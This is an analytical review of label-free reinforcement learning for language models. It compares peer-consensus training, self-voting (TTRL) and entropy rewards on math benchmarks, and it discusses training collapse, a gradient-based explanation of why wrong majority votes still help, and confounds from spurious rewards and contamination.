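By the published figures, peer consensus at 7B matched or beat the model's own votes only on GSM8K and was about half a point behind on the other two benchmarks, although Liu writes that it matched or beat them on all three. Liu ran each experiment once and treats differences below a point as noise, but the noise may be larger. On GSM8K, the 7B model gained 4.0 points more from its peers' consensus than from the true answers to the same questions. If chance can produce that gap, it could also produce the small model's three-point advantage on MATH-500.

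In another variant of the experiment, the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already solved 76% of MATH-500. None of the three targets, including the true answers, improved it. A peer-agreement reward tested on such a model would match ground-truth training, but this would not be evidence that the reward works.

### When training collapses

Average scores at the end of a run don't show how accuracy changed during training. Yang and colleagues tracked accuracy on MATH-500 throughout training and found that TTRL's accuracy collapsed in the later stages on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B. The majority answers that TTRL used as targets also became less accurate. On the two smaller models, TTRL stayed below Co-RL for most of training but didn't collapse in the same way.

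Methods that reward confidence failed differently. With RENT, which rewards low entropy, the rewards within a group became nearly identical, responses grew to the 3,072-token limit, and accuracy then collapsed. Co-RL's rewards kept varying, and its responses stayed about the same length. By the end of training, both larger models were about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 with Co-RL than with TTRL.

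This gap is hard to reconcile with the final scores unless the team stopped some runs early. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.4% on MATH-500 with TTRL and 76.4% with Co-RL+. The TTRL score presumably comes from a version of the model saved before the collapse. Yang and colleagues say they used such a version for Granite-3.3-2B, whose TTRL run also collapsed. A partner therefore adds about two points on this benchmark if training stops at the right moment, and about 22 if it runs to the end. That moment is hard to find without labels, so stability may be the more important advantage of peer agreement, even though the accuracy tables hardly show it.

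Classical co-training tends to stop helping once its learners become alike. Under Co-RL, two copies of one model quickly reached high agreement, whereas models from different families kept disagreeing on more questions. In a run with two image models, agreement stayed well below 100% while the targets they exchanged became steadily more accurate, so disagreement can persist while both models learn. But these runs made only one or two passes through the questions, so they can't show whether models from different families would also become alike in longer training.

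Zhang and colleagues also present stability as the main benefit of Co-rewarding, and say that it trained without collapse where other label-free methods failed. Delayed feedback from a slow teacher may therefore be enough to prevent collapse, without a partner from another model family.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on a model's own votes often works better than the votes' error rate would suggest. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects published comparisons. In the six that trained on a model's own current votes and didn't use the test questions for training, the method achieved 55% to 100% of the gain from training on true answers. In Yang and colleagues' trials, TTRL achieved 79% of that gain on average. We need to understand why self-agreement does so well before we can explain what a peer adds.

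Wilson and colleagues argue that single questions are the wrong unit of analysis. For each question, GRPO computes a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's weights. A training step adds up the gradients of a batch, often a hundred questions or more, and changes the weights once. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong majority answer therefore has little effect on the model's output for its own question. It does harm only if the errors from many questions push the weights in the same direction.

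The gradients from true answers have a common component, so they add up, whereas unrelated errors mostly cancel. Similarly, a random walk of a hundred one-metre steps usually ends about ten metres from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction end a hundred metres away.

To express this in a formula, let B be the number of questions in a batch and ε the share with a wrong majority answer. Let ρ_g be the average alignment between the true-answer gradients of different questions, where 0 means no common direction and 1 means the same direction. Let ρ_e be the same for the errors, counting only the part of each error that points away from the true update. If errors and true-answer gradients are equally long on average, the size R of the total error relative to the true update satisfies

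R² = ε (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

The next table shows how far the errors turn the update away from the true direction when 40% of the majority answers are wrong. It uses ρ_g = 0.02, which is close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors with a common direction (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 2,560 | 5° | 22° |
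| No limit | 0° | 22° |

A larger batch can compensate for any error rate when the errors are unrelated, but no batch size removes errors that share a common direction. This resembles the old distinction between random label noise and systematic mistakes like the spam filter's.

Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients of five Qwen and Llama models before training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the true-answer gradients of different questions were 30 to 60 times more aligned than the errors from majority voting, whose alignment was about as low as for random rewards. They then compared whole updates by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for the random selection of questions, they found that the vote-based and true-answer updates had a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, on all five models. Even when the majority answer was wrong, the vote-based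 update for Qwen3-4B-Base made the right answer more likely in 82% of cases, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

Randomly reversing 20% of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's true rewards left the corrected cosine between the resulting update and the true direction at 1. Reversing the same share by a rule that penalised the longest right responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones lowered it to 0.29. At 30%, the rule produced an update that pointed slightly away from the true direction, while random reversals still did no harm.

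Matching updates still led to different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once on true answers and once on its own votes, using the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 26.2 points with true answers and 23.7 points with votes. With a vote over 64 answers, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.5% after training on true answers, but only to 77.2% after training on the model's own votes. Training on votes mainly made the model give its usual answer more consistently, but it also corrected some of those answers. Of the 66 hardest test problems with a wrong majority answer, 13 ended up with a right one, and the model hadn't trained on any of them.

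The errors may also build up over time. Wilson and colleagues followed them for only nine training steps, but the errors at different steps shared a slight common direction, and their sum grew a little faster than a random walk. In longer runs that return to the same questions, this buildup could contribute to collapses like TTRL's, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Gains that have little to do with the labels

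Wilson and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, for the finding that Qwen models benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness. They also cite work that attributes some gains to contamination, meaning that a model had already seen test questions in pretraining. If a Qwen model improves after training on a partner's answers, that alone is therefore weak evidence that it learned from those answers.

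This problem affects most of the evidence on peer agreement. Liu trained only Qwen models, and Zhang and colleagues trained mostly Qwen models. Yang and colleagues' results are more informative because their Llama models also improved, by 5.2 and 3.0 points, compared with 7.2 and 7.9 for the Qwen models. Phi-4-mini and Granite-3.3-2B each gained almost four points in the three-model rings. Yang and colleagues' comparison with TTRL also helps, because any benefit from training itself should appear under both methods. Co-RL+ outperformed TTRL by 2.0 and 3.4 points for the Qwen models, and by 0.8 and 1.6 for the Llama models. The trials did not include a run with random rewards, which would show how much of each model's total gain depends on informative labels.

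Spurious rewards are also a problem for the gradient account. In Wilson and colleagues' measurements, a random reward has no consistent direction, so by their criterion training on it shouldn't improve a model. Yet Qwen models reportedly do improve with a random reward, so the direction of the average update can't fully explain why accuracy rises. Wilson and colleagues trained only a Qwen model, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

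### What is left for a peer to correct

If unrelated errors cancel within a batch, a peer is most useful against errors that recur across many questions. Suppose a model often fails to convert units. Its wrong votes on physics problems would push its weights in a common direction, and a partner would supply targets that push the other way only if it didn't make the same mistake. Liu found one such shared error in chemistry, where four models from different developers all gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram.

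The gradient measurements also suggest a possible drawback of taking targets from a source other than the current model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues labelled the trained model's responses with the majority answers of its starting version. These answers were right for 33% of the questions, almost as often as the current model's votes (35%). But the resulting update contained only 63% of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for current votes. Version II of Co-rewarding also uses a teacher that lags behind the policy, though by less. The majority answer of a partner from another model family may also be one that the learner seldom gives, even though the partner isn't an older version of the learner.

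Wilson and colleagues did not measure updates from a peer's votes. Their method could do so with little extra compute, because it stores a compressed gradient for every response and can use these gradients to compute the update for any reward. Given a second model's majority answers to the same questions, researchers could use it to test whether a partner's errors share a direction, and whether partners from other model families bring the update closer to the true update than partners from the same family.
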